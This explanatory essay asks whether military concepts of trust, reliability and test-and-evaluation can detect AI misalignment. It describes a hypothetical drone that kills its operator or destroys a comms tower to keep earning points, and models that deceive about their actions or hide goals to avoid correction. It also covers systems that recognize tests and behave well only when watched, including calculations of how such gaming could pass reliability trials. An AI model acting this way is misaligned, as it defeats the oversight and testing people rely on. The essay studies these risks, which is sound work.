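# Describing AI misalignment in military terms: trust, reliability, predictability and human judgment

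## What is AI misalignment, and why describe it in military terms?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives other than those its developers or operators intended. The term comes from machine learning research, in which engineers train a system on examples or rewards instead of writing its rules by hand, so they cannot simply read its code to find out what objectives it has learned. Military officials use an older vocabulary to judge machines. They ask whether a system is reliable and predictable, whether its users can trust it, and whether people keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. Whether those terms cover misalignment matters in practice because defense ministries now want the same kinds of AI models that alignment researchers study. A US Air Force officer brought the two vocabularies together in public in 2023, when he told a story about a drone.

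### The drone story of 2023

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke about the benefits and hazards of autonomous weapons at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air and space combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. According to Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's own account of the event, he described a simulated test of an AI-enabled drone. The drone's mission was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and it earned points for each one it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator's refusals sometimes kept it from earning points. Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried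 the operator's orders instead.

The first press reports took this for a simulation that the Air Force had run. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) said that no real person had been harmed. Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that on 2 June the service's spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that it had conducted any such simulation and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment". The Society added a correction to its website the same day. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) records that in the correction Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Full Fact could not establish where it originated. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run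 the experiment but would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

The episode is therefore no evidence about how any real drone behaves, but invented numbers can illustrate its logic. Suppose that each destroyed site earns 10 points and that the operator refuses three strikes out of ten. An obedient drone earns 70 points from ten sites, while a drone that first removes the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that score to 50, which is worse than obedience, but destroying the tower still earns 100, so the drone still has an incentive to block the operator's refusals. The story also assumes that the drone may fire when it hears nothing, which is hard to reconcile with an operator who gives the final go-ahead. If every launch required a positive "yes", the drone would earn no points after killing the operator, although it could still gain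 many by forging a "yes".

Specialists interviewed for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) doubted the story from the start. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped develop its policies on autonomous systems, said that learning systems rarely reach a higher understanding and turn on their controllers, and that far more often they follow directions literally or exploit a flaw in their reward. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

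In Hamilton's story, the drone's sensors, guidance and weapons all work. The drone is good at what its scoring rewarded, but that was not what its trainers wanted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. The words "to a party" matter in an armed force because the manufacturer, the operator and the commander may each intend something different. The paper also distinguishes alignment from control, because good enough safeguards can contain a misaligned system. Hamilton's drone was misaligned as soon as it learned to value destroyed sites above orders, but its operators lost control of it only later, when it attacked.

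### Four causes of harm

A drone could kill its own operator for four different reasons. One is malfunction, in which a component or program fails to do what its builders intended. In 1991 a software timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The case appears in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They judge that decades of investment in testing have dealt reasonably well with such errors in conventional software, because engineers can trace its explicit rules.

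Another possibility is enemy interference, such as jamming the drone's radio link, feeding false data to its sensors or corrupting the data it learns from. The remedy is security. In human misuse, someone with access to a working drone orders it to do harm, and it obeys. Making systems more obedient does not prevent this and may make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by people, although they think alignment does not have to do so in principle.

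The remaining cause is goal-directed failure, in which the system competently pursues the wrong goal. From the outside, this may look like enemy interference, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools detect both. But misalignment can arise in training without any enemy.

These four causes resemble a scheme from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort severe harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include instinctive biases picked up in training. In mistakes, nobody has bad intent, and the system does not know that its output will cause harm. They add structural risks, which arise among many people, organizations and systems with no single one at fault.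 A military example might be two opposing forces whose machines escalate against each other. The DeepMind scheme has no separate category for the enemy, but there is reason to include one in a military list. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human, and the four causes here may also overlap.

Other classifications group goal-directed failure with breakdowns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places possible loss of control under "malfunctions", next to reliability problems, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. This grouping hides a difference in what helps. A targeting system that makes errors because it is not capable enough improves with more capability. But if it has learned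 to aim at the wrong things, CNAS points out, more capability may only make it better at finding them. The errors of a system with the wrong goal are also more likely to add up, because they all push in one direction, and they may go unnoticed in development as long as the wrong goal and the right one call for the same behavior.

### How a system comes to pursue the wrong goal

Specification gaming means meeting the literal wording or measure of a task while defeating its purpose. When it happens in training, researchers also call it reward hacking. In one experiment, a robot arm trained on human ratings placed itself between the camera and an object, which made the people watching think it had grasped the object.

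Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the measure is right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. For example, one agent had always found a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right-hand end.

A system behaves deceptively when it gives people a false impression of what it is doing or can do. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes claimed to have taken actions that, according to its written reasoning, it had not taken.

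Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, illustrate these ideas with invented battlefield scenarios. For reward hacking, they imagine a weapon that is tasked with reducing the enemy's presence, as measured by the sound of gunfire, and starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. For goal misgeneralization, they imagine a surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements but follows humanitarian convoys. The convoy scenario is less convincing, because a drone that merely mistook trucks for tanks would do the same thing. Better sensors would distinguish the two cases, because they would fix the classification error, but a drone with a misgeneralized goal would keep following convoys even after identifying them correctly.

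People also use the word "misalignment" more loosely. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Carter Musheno applies it to any behavior that diverges from what developers or users intended. Musheno places these behaviors on a range, from ordinary errors such as made-up facts, through exploited loopholes and concealment, to lasting goals hostile to human control. Musheno writes that no study has demonstrated such goals in a deployed model.

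It is less certain how far the rest of the range occurs outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies, checking whether each measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold in real use. None of the studies did well on the last test. The review rates reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and strategic deception as "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the strength of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a generation behind the frontier, so its cautious grades are a poor guide to what newer models do.

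### The military terms and the people who own them

TWZ's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* reports that Hamilton's anecdote served as an example of the need to build trust in autonomous weapons. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify that trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. The Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the US Department of Defense, discussed trust in its 2012 and 2016 studies of autonomy. In practice, trust is a term used by commanders, who decide whether to send a system on a mission. They also use the term "commander's intent" for a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits.

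Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The officials who write the requirements decide what "as required" means and which conditions count. During test and evaluation, testers check whether the system meets those requirements and works in realistic conditions, both before and after fielding. They also supply much of the evidence for predictability, which is how well people can anticipate what a system will do in a given situation.

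Lawyers and policy officials oversee "appropriate levels of human judgment", the US standard for human involvement in the use of force by autonomous weapons, set by Directive 3000.09. Lawyers also advise commanders on distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians, and on proportionality, the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected. In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025), a review of a popular book on the subject, the US Army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind explains why these are hard to quantify. A commander's intent may arrive in a phone call, an email or a meeting, and it may change every day. Programmers would have to capture and quantify each change, test the result and retest it after experts comment, all at the pace of combat. A strike may be proportionate in one context, and an otherwise identical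 strike excessive in another, because of facts that no battlefield sensor can observe. If somebody converts such guidance into a score anyway, the result is a crude substitute, such as points for destroyed missile sites.

Responsibility for these terms is changing. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described an early December memo with deadlines for setting it up. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

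### The case for translation and the case against

Institutions act on problems for which they have words, budgets and tests, as the reaction to Hamilton showed. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that her first thought was "this is why we test", and then named the alignment problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, pointed to the review under Directive 3000.09. Testing and review both already had staff and authority. A problem described to the Pentagon only as "misalignment" has no such established process, and Musheno finds policymakers less aware of misalignment than of misuse.

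Military practice also fits part of the problem fairly well. Commercial developers have often trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but national security work requires keeping secrets, deceiving an enemy and sometimes using force, all only with proper authority. Armed forces have long demanded this of people, and CNAS expects them to demand it of AI systems too, though it considers this harder than ordinary alignment.

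One objection to translating misalignment into military terms is that a familiar word may replace the problem with an easier one. Shanahan said that the review process "would have caught anything like this". That is believable for a drone that shoots at its own operator in a simulation, where everyone can see the failure, but much less believable for a goal that produces correct behavior in every test that resembles training. The coin-seeking agent would have passed any number of such tests.

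The Pentagon's own vocabulary already treats alignment as a matter of behavior. As CNAS notes, the lexicon of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values "in their behaviors and outputs". By that definition, a system with the wrong goal counts as aligned as long as its outputs look right. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) makes alignment a criterion of military readiness, requiring a system to stay within lawful orders, mission objectives and ethical limits. This requirement is sensible, but it also covers bias and made-up facts, and its remedies include rule-based filters. An office could make real progress on bias and made-up facts without learning anything about what its system is pursuing. The framework acknowledges that complete assurance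 of alignment is arguably impossible, but it still favors caution because unaligned behavior could be catastrophic.

The objection is strong against using "reliability" or "trust" as a synonym for alignment, but weaker against assigning alignment work to the people already responsible for reliability and trust. CNAS recommends roughly this approach, in which agencies treat alignment as a challenge within acquisition, testing and deployment that is related to reliability but distinct from it. Whether a given translation is good enough depends on what it leads requirements writers and testers to do. For the coin-seeking agent, it would need to lead one of them to have the coin moved.

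## Can calibrated trust detect a system that only appears to share its operator's goals?

The idea that people can trust a machine comes from engineering psychology, which studies how people use machines, and from management research on trust between colleagues. Both fields' accounts of trust can include what a system is trying to achieve, but military researchers have mostly measured other things.

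### Two theories of trust

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Trust can be badly calibrated in either direction. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted the navigation system too much and did not step in after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

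Good calibration also requires what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust follows changes in a system's capability from one function or moment to the next. Two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war show what can happen without it. Razin, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of the Pentagon's operational test office, describe them in *Developing AI Trust* (2024). The Patriot missile system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. Its operators had time to stop both engagements, but their training and the system's earlier successes had led them to trust it. Success against missiles was poor evidence that it could recognize friendly aircraft. Prewar tests had included only a few live intercepts of aircraft, and friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands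 of sorties during the war.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) deals with trust between two people at work and defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. This willingness depends on the other person's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence means wanting to do that person good for reasons other than profit. Mayer and colleagues argue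 that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and will keep bad news to themselves.

### Where alignment would fit

Lee and See match purpose in machines with benevolence in people, and questions about alignment concern both. Razin and Alexander come close to saying this when they describe benevolence as the expectation that the trusted party "supports, aligns with, or shares the specific goal being entrusted".

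However, neither concept fits exactly. Lee and See wrote that automation "lacks intentionality", so they treated a machine's purpose as whatever its designers intended. That works for an autopilot, but a system that learns its goals in training may end up with goals its designers never had. An operator who reads the manual learns only what the designers wanted. Lee and See cite an experiment in which a written description of the automation's purpose was enough to give operators high initial trust.

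Benevolence poses a difficulty because it is directed at a particular person. Mayer and colleagues observe that a manager who is benevolent toward an employee may try to protect that employee from the consequences of a mistake, while a less benevolent manager may put the company first. A drone that was benevolent toward its operator might protect the operator at the expense of the mission, and the commander would have good reason to call it misaligned. Armed forces would also want an aligned system to have integrity, because it must follow lawful orders regardless of who benefits.

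### What military researchers measure

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. IDA developed one of them, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), for defense use. Four of its nine questions cover how well the operator understands the system, and five cover the system's performance. The test has no category for purpose.

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), an IDA report for the Pentagon's test office, begins with a definition of trust between people, in which one person is confident that the other "will not exploit him or her". It adapts this to machines as confidence that the system is capable and reliable enough to complete the task, which leaves out exploitation and, with it, the system's purpose.

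The report also describes an experiment in which 294 people recruited online sorted pictures of full bullet cartridges and empty casings. They could call on a program named Helper, which was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. On average, their trust levelled off after about 15 trials. Their final TOAST scores did not correlate with how much they relied on Helper, which is a weakness in the scale even if performance is all that matters. Helper could make mistakes but had no goal of its own, so the experiment could not show whether people would notice if it did. But in a presentation three months earlier, Porter and Fealing had recommended the scale for "any human using any system".

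Leaving intent out was sensible because operators disliked older questionnaires that attributed intentions to simple machines and gave lower-quality answers as a result. Questions about motives are odd for software that only keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, but less odd for a system that plans.

Other work on trust has a similar emphasis. In the process-control experiments of *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that US service members' trust in AI partners depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. A paper from RUSI, a British defense think tank, looks beyond performance to military organization and culture, but defines trust in AI "without reference to intentionality or morality" on the system's part. At least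 one academic questionnaire does score purpose separately, but questionnaires record only what operators believe, and operators may mistakenly believe that a system shares their goal.

Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) give much more weight to intent in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*. They want operators to know the system's goals and priorities, such as whether it will sacrifice efficiency to reduce threats. They also want users to watch it handle conflicting goals and ethical dilemmas, which is a good way to find out whether it pursues the intended goal or one that resembles it. But they also recommend that designers trace goal-based behavior back to the code, which does not work for a goal that a system learned in training.

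### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish two kinds of trust. One requires only that the trusted thing be predictable or reliable, and it suits all sorts of equipment. They think a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough for this kind of trust in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would therefore need the kind of trust they have in people, which depends on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. They found that acquisition, training and deployment at the time gave soldiers no way to develop it.

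Roff and Danks call the two kinds of trust "thin" and "thick" in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk on the same subject. Thin trust is enough for a vehicle, because the reasons for what it does are purely mechanical. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation they will face. A soldier who knows why a comrade acts can judge what that comrade will do in a new situation. An autonomous weapon is neither a mere tool nor a comrade, since it can do new things even in familiar conditions, and human ideas of belief and desire may not describe it. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least in the near future, more autonomy will mean less trust.

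This comes much closer to the alignment problem than TOAST does, because a weapon's values determine what it does in situations that haven't been rehearsed. The remedies are less convincing. Roff and Danks suggest a specialist handler, like a military animal's handler, and joint training with the whole unit in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Both would familiarize soldiers with the weapon's behavior and might expose a wrong goal that shows up in ordinary work. But a system that is behaving well for tactical reasons may have little reason to stop during low-stakes missions. Their other suggestion, a new development and acquisition process that helps everyone understand the weapon, is more promising because it could provide evidence other than behavior.

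Thick trust can also become thin trust when institutions apply it. *Principles into Practice*, a British teaching resource on military ethics, links Roff and Danks's idea to JSP 936, a British defense policy on AI, and recommends continuously assessing a system's performance and risks to foster trust. Such assessment is worth doing, but performance data mainly support thin trust.

### Whose trust, and in what?

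Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for IDA, would rather drop the word "trust" in most cases. He argues that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI as a single thing, and wrong to think that designers can "build it in". A commander needs enough justified confidence to authorize a system, an operator needs to know when to rely on it, and the public may need a different kind of reassurance. For example, when American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicized that the captain's wife was on the first flight. This was irrelevant to regulators but might well have swayed passengers.

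Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly, and that the people meant to work with it dependably do so. To establish this, he recommends assurance cases, which safety and cybersecurity engineers already use. An assurance case is a set of explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Testing supplies the evidence that each argument needs.

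This helps anyone worried about misalignment because it turns a vague wish for trust into claims that people can dispute. For Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, the claim might be that it will obey a refusal even when obeying lowers its score and nobody is watching. Testers would have to explain what evidence could support that. But Tate's framework does not require anyone to make the claim, and an evaluator could easily take "dependably" to mean a long record of successful runs.

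In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025), a former Army officer, argues that operators' definition of "trustworthy" should prevail. Plummer expects engineers to define the word as technical assurance, lawyers and officials to emphasize explainability and human control, and operators to judge a system by whether they are willing to use it in combat. Plummer asks Congress to require an operator trust assessment before AI systems enter production. The proposed questions are whether a system works with poor communications, reduces mental load, and fails gracefully, and whether staff without an engineering degree can connect it to other systems.

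A system with the wrong goal could do well on all of them. Operators can easily notice clumsy or fragile equipment, but they would struggle to notice a goal that calls for the same actions as their own. Plummer's call for more field trials is more useful here, since trials expose a system to conditions its developers did not foresee, where a misgeneralized goal may become visible.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is the right test for only some military AI. It suits a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. It is less suited to plans and predictions, because a plan can fail despite being the best available, or succeed despite resting on spurious correlations. Pfaff would have commanders ask how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its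 environment. Over repeated decisions, they would examine whether it presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations and improves after feedback. Citing other researchers, Pfaff also warns that AI may be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to it.

Pfaff's point about plans creates a problem for his own remedy. A commander who cannot tell whether a failed plan was the best available also cannot easily tell whether the planning system was optimizing for a different goal. Feedback might still reveal a consistent bias in the system's advice, especially if the staff record the options it ranked low.

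### Why good behavior does not reveal goals

Lee and See describe how people observe automation's performance, infer from it how the automation works, and infer from that what it is for. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a good outcome can likewise improve a person's view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The weak step in this reasoning is the inference from good results to good intentions.

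A drone that does the right thing may share its operator's goal. It may have a different goal that happened to require the same action, as the coin-seeking agent did in training. Or it may behave well as a means to something else, for example because misbehavior would lead its developers to retrain it. An operator who sees only situations in which all three kinds of drone would act alike cannot tell them apart by watching for longer, so all three earn the same trust.

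In an invented example, a commander starts with an 80 percent chance that a drone is competent and shares the mission's goal, a 10 percent chance that it shares the goal but is clumsy, and a 10 percent chance that it is competent but has a hidden goal and behaves well only to avoid correction. Either kind of competent drone would succeed on 99 percent of supervised missions, and the clumsy one on 80 percent. After 50 successes in a row, the commander can almost rule out clumsiness and should expect a 99 percent success rate under supervision. That trust is well calibrated, but the successes don't help the commander tell whether the drone shares the goal, because both kinds of competent drone were equally likely to produce them. The odds are still 8 to 1 in favor of the competent drone that shares the goal, and the probability of a hidden goal has risen slightly, from 10 to 11 percent.

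Trusting the drone then changes the conditions that produced its good record. Mayer and colleagues note that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and a commander who trusts the drone will probably watch it less and delegate more. A drone that behaved well only to avoid correction then has less reason to behave well. Specificity offers some protection, because a careful commander can limit trust to the missions and level of monitoring under which the drone has already been observed. But that limit excludes situations that nobody rehearsed, where much of the value of autonomy lies.

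People trust colleagues without seeing into their minds, but they have more to go on than supervised conduct, including a colleague's reputation and a shared understanding of human motives. They may lack such an understanding of a trained machine. Mayer and colleagues also warn that strong controls can inhibit trust, because others may attribute good conduct to the controls, and a system under test is under very strong control. None of this makes a hidden goal likely. The 10 percent in the example was an assumption, and the argument shows only that a clean record under supervision cannot reduce it.

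Observation becomes useful again when the two goals call for different actions. Suppose the drone with the hidden goal would misbehave in half of all tests in which nobody seemed to be watching. Five clean results in such tests would then cut the odds of a hidden goal from 1 to 8 down to 1 to 256. The calculation fails if the drone can recognize the tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point formally. It concludes that behavior alone cannot establish alignment if a model can adapt to evaluation, and that evaluators also need to examine the model's internal workings.

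### Evidence from training and from inside the system

The best reply to the argument is that evaluators can study how developers trained a system as well as how it behaves. Anyone who read the coin-seeking agent's training records could have predicted its confusion before testing it. The scoring rules of Hamilton's drone would have been just as revealing, because every refusal hurt the drone's score. Such records rarely establish which goal a system learned, since several goals may fit the same training, but testers can use them to decide which goals to try to separate. A ministry that buys a finished model would need the developer to share these records.

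Evaluators can also look for signs of a goal in a model's internal activity, which is known as interpretability research. In Lee and See's terms this is evidence about process, and they allowed that analyzing internal mechanisms could support conclusions about purpose. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't provide the same kind of evidence, because an explanation is one more piece of behavior. Razin and Alexander cite research in which the appearance of transparency increased users' trust, whether or not the transparency was real.

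Research from 2026 makes a stronger case that such evidence is necessary than that armed forces can already depend on it. Researchers test their methods on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden behavior or other flaw. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviors to evaluate auditing techniques. A technique that works on these models may not detect a goal that arises by accident. *The model organism lottery*, a July 2026 paper cited in *How to train your model organism* (2026), reports that the interpretability of model organisms depends strongly on how researchers trained them. Another paper cited there reports that narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited task, leaves clearly readable traces inside a model. A goal that developed gradually over ordinary training might leave fainter traces.

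The difference could matter a great deal to the commander with the drone. Suppose that an internal check raises an alarm for 80 percent of drones with a hidden goal and for 10 percent of those without one. If it raises no alarm, the odds of a hidden goal fall from 1:8 to 1:36. But if the 80 percent was measured on planted goals, and the check catches only 20 percent of goals that arise by accident, the same result lowers the odds only to 1:9.

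## What do reliability tests show about a system that may behave differently in use?

Commanders judge for themselves whether to trust a system, but engineers measure its reliability. They decide what counts as a failure, set the conditions and length of a mission, and estimate how often the system completes it without failing. They usually express a missile's reliability as the chance that a launch succeeds, and a truck's more often as the average distance between breakdowns. The evidence comes from developmental tests, in which engineers check a design against its specification, and operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the system in conditions that resemble combat.

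A record of successful trials supports a claim about future missions only if the trials resemble those missions, are independent of one another and involve a system that does not change. These assumptions are reasonable for a batch of fuses but much harder to defend for an AI model that can detect when it is being tested.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose the requirement is 99 percent reliability, or no more than one failure in 100 missions. A single success proves very little, because a system that failed half the time would also succeed on its first trial half the time. Testers therefore ask how long a run of successes would be surprising if the system fell short. If its true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need this chance to be no greater than 1 − C,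 which gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Under the formula, a system must complete 299 trials without a failure to show 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. To show 99.9 percent, it must complete 2,995. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to show 99 percent. Even a system that fails only once in 1,000 missions, a tenth of the allowed rate, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

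The 95 percent describes the test procedure. A system that falls short of the requirement will pass no more than 5 percent of the time. A system that passes does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to meet it before the test.

### Ranking hazards by severity and probability

A drone that fails to take off and a drone that bombs its own base each count as one failure in a reliability figure. System safety engineers distinguish such failures by severity. Under MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard that the Pentagon issued in 2012, they assign each hazard to one of four categories, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which includes deaths and losses of $10 million or more. They also rate the hazard's probability from "frequent" to "improbable", with a separate level for eliminated hazards. They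 then use a matrix to convert the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Higher risks must be accepted by more senior officials.

An attack on the operator by Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone would be catastrophic, but its probability is hard to estimate. The example values in the standard's appendix put "improbable" below one in a million, and showing that with 95 percent confidence would take almost three million trials without a failure. A system with the wrong goal may not even have a single stable probability of failure. The probability for Hamilton's drone would have depended on how often its operator refused strikes, since the drone would have had no reason to attack one who approved them all.

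The standard partly avoids this problem for software. Engineers combine severity with the amount of control the software has, because they cannot base a software function's probability of failure on historical data. Software that controls dangerous hardware with nobody able to intervene gets the strictest checks, including analysis of its design and code. An autonomous weapon would therefore get close scrutiny without anyone having to estimate how likely a wrong goal is. However, analyzing the code is little help with a trained model.

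The standard's order of preference for remedies is more useful. Engineers should eliminate a hazard through design if they can, add safety devices if they cannot, and rely on warnings and training last. Requiring an unforgeable code from the operator for each launch would protect people whatever the drone's goal.

### Trials that a system can recognize

Suppose a drone fails in 20 percent of real missions but never fails when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every test, it passes 299 in a row, and the testers correctly calculate that it is at least 99 percent reliable under test conditions. If it could not recognize tests, its chance of passing all 299 would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Running 2,995 trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the drone would pass those too.

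A machine can behave differently in tests and in use without having any goal of its own. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and to use their pollution controls fully only during those tests. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers found higher emissions when they measured them on the road. The concern with AI models is that they may learn to recognize tests without anyone programming them to.

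There is good evidence that models can tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, who had reported scores as high as 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps. Agentic tasks are closer to military use than chat is.

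Li and colleagues say their method gives an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because it asks them directly. It also assumes that the models answer honestly. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is several releases old, so current models may well do better.

A system that recognizes tests imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.89, could still make the result of a 299-trial test misleading. A drone that behaved well in the 80 percent of tests it recognized, and failed at its usual rate of 20 percent in the rest, would fail in 4 percent of trials, and testers would almost certainly catch it. But a system could also behave well whenever it was unsure. Suppose that its estimates of how real a situation is follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real missions, and that they overlap enough to give an AUROC of 0.89. If it misbehaved only when very confident that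 a mission was real, it could do so in about 14 percent of real missions and still have an even chance of passing all 299 trials. This calculation is hypothetical, and nobody has observed a system using such a strategy on a weapons range.

### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

Whether a system recognizes that it is being tested matters to testers only if it affects what the system does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats recognition and its effect on behavior as separate questions in eight experiments on 37 open models. It argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

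The most direct experiments alter a model's internal activity to make it more or less aware that it is being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this while asking models to carry out harmful tasks, and awareness had opposite effects in two models. When they made Qwen3 less aware in realistic scenarios, the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from about 20 to 42 percent, which suggests that awareness had been hiding some of the risk. When they made QwQ more aware, its share rose from 36 to 56 percent, perhaps because it treated the scenario as an exercise without real consequences.

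Anthropic got a result like Qwen3's with a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On some misalignment tests, according to CNAS, the model indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model became more likely to misbehave.

Other experiments found that awareness of being tested had little effect by itself. When researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, the models' answers mostly changed very little. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse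 in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did. Its success rate moved substantially in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

This may help to explain a small but worrying result from November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat, but in only 7 percent when one added line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. That line reveals what is being measured as well as that it is a test. The cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws that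 nobody had designed as a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

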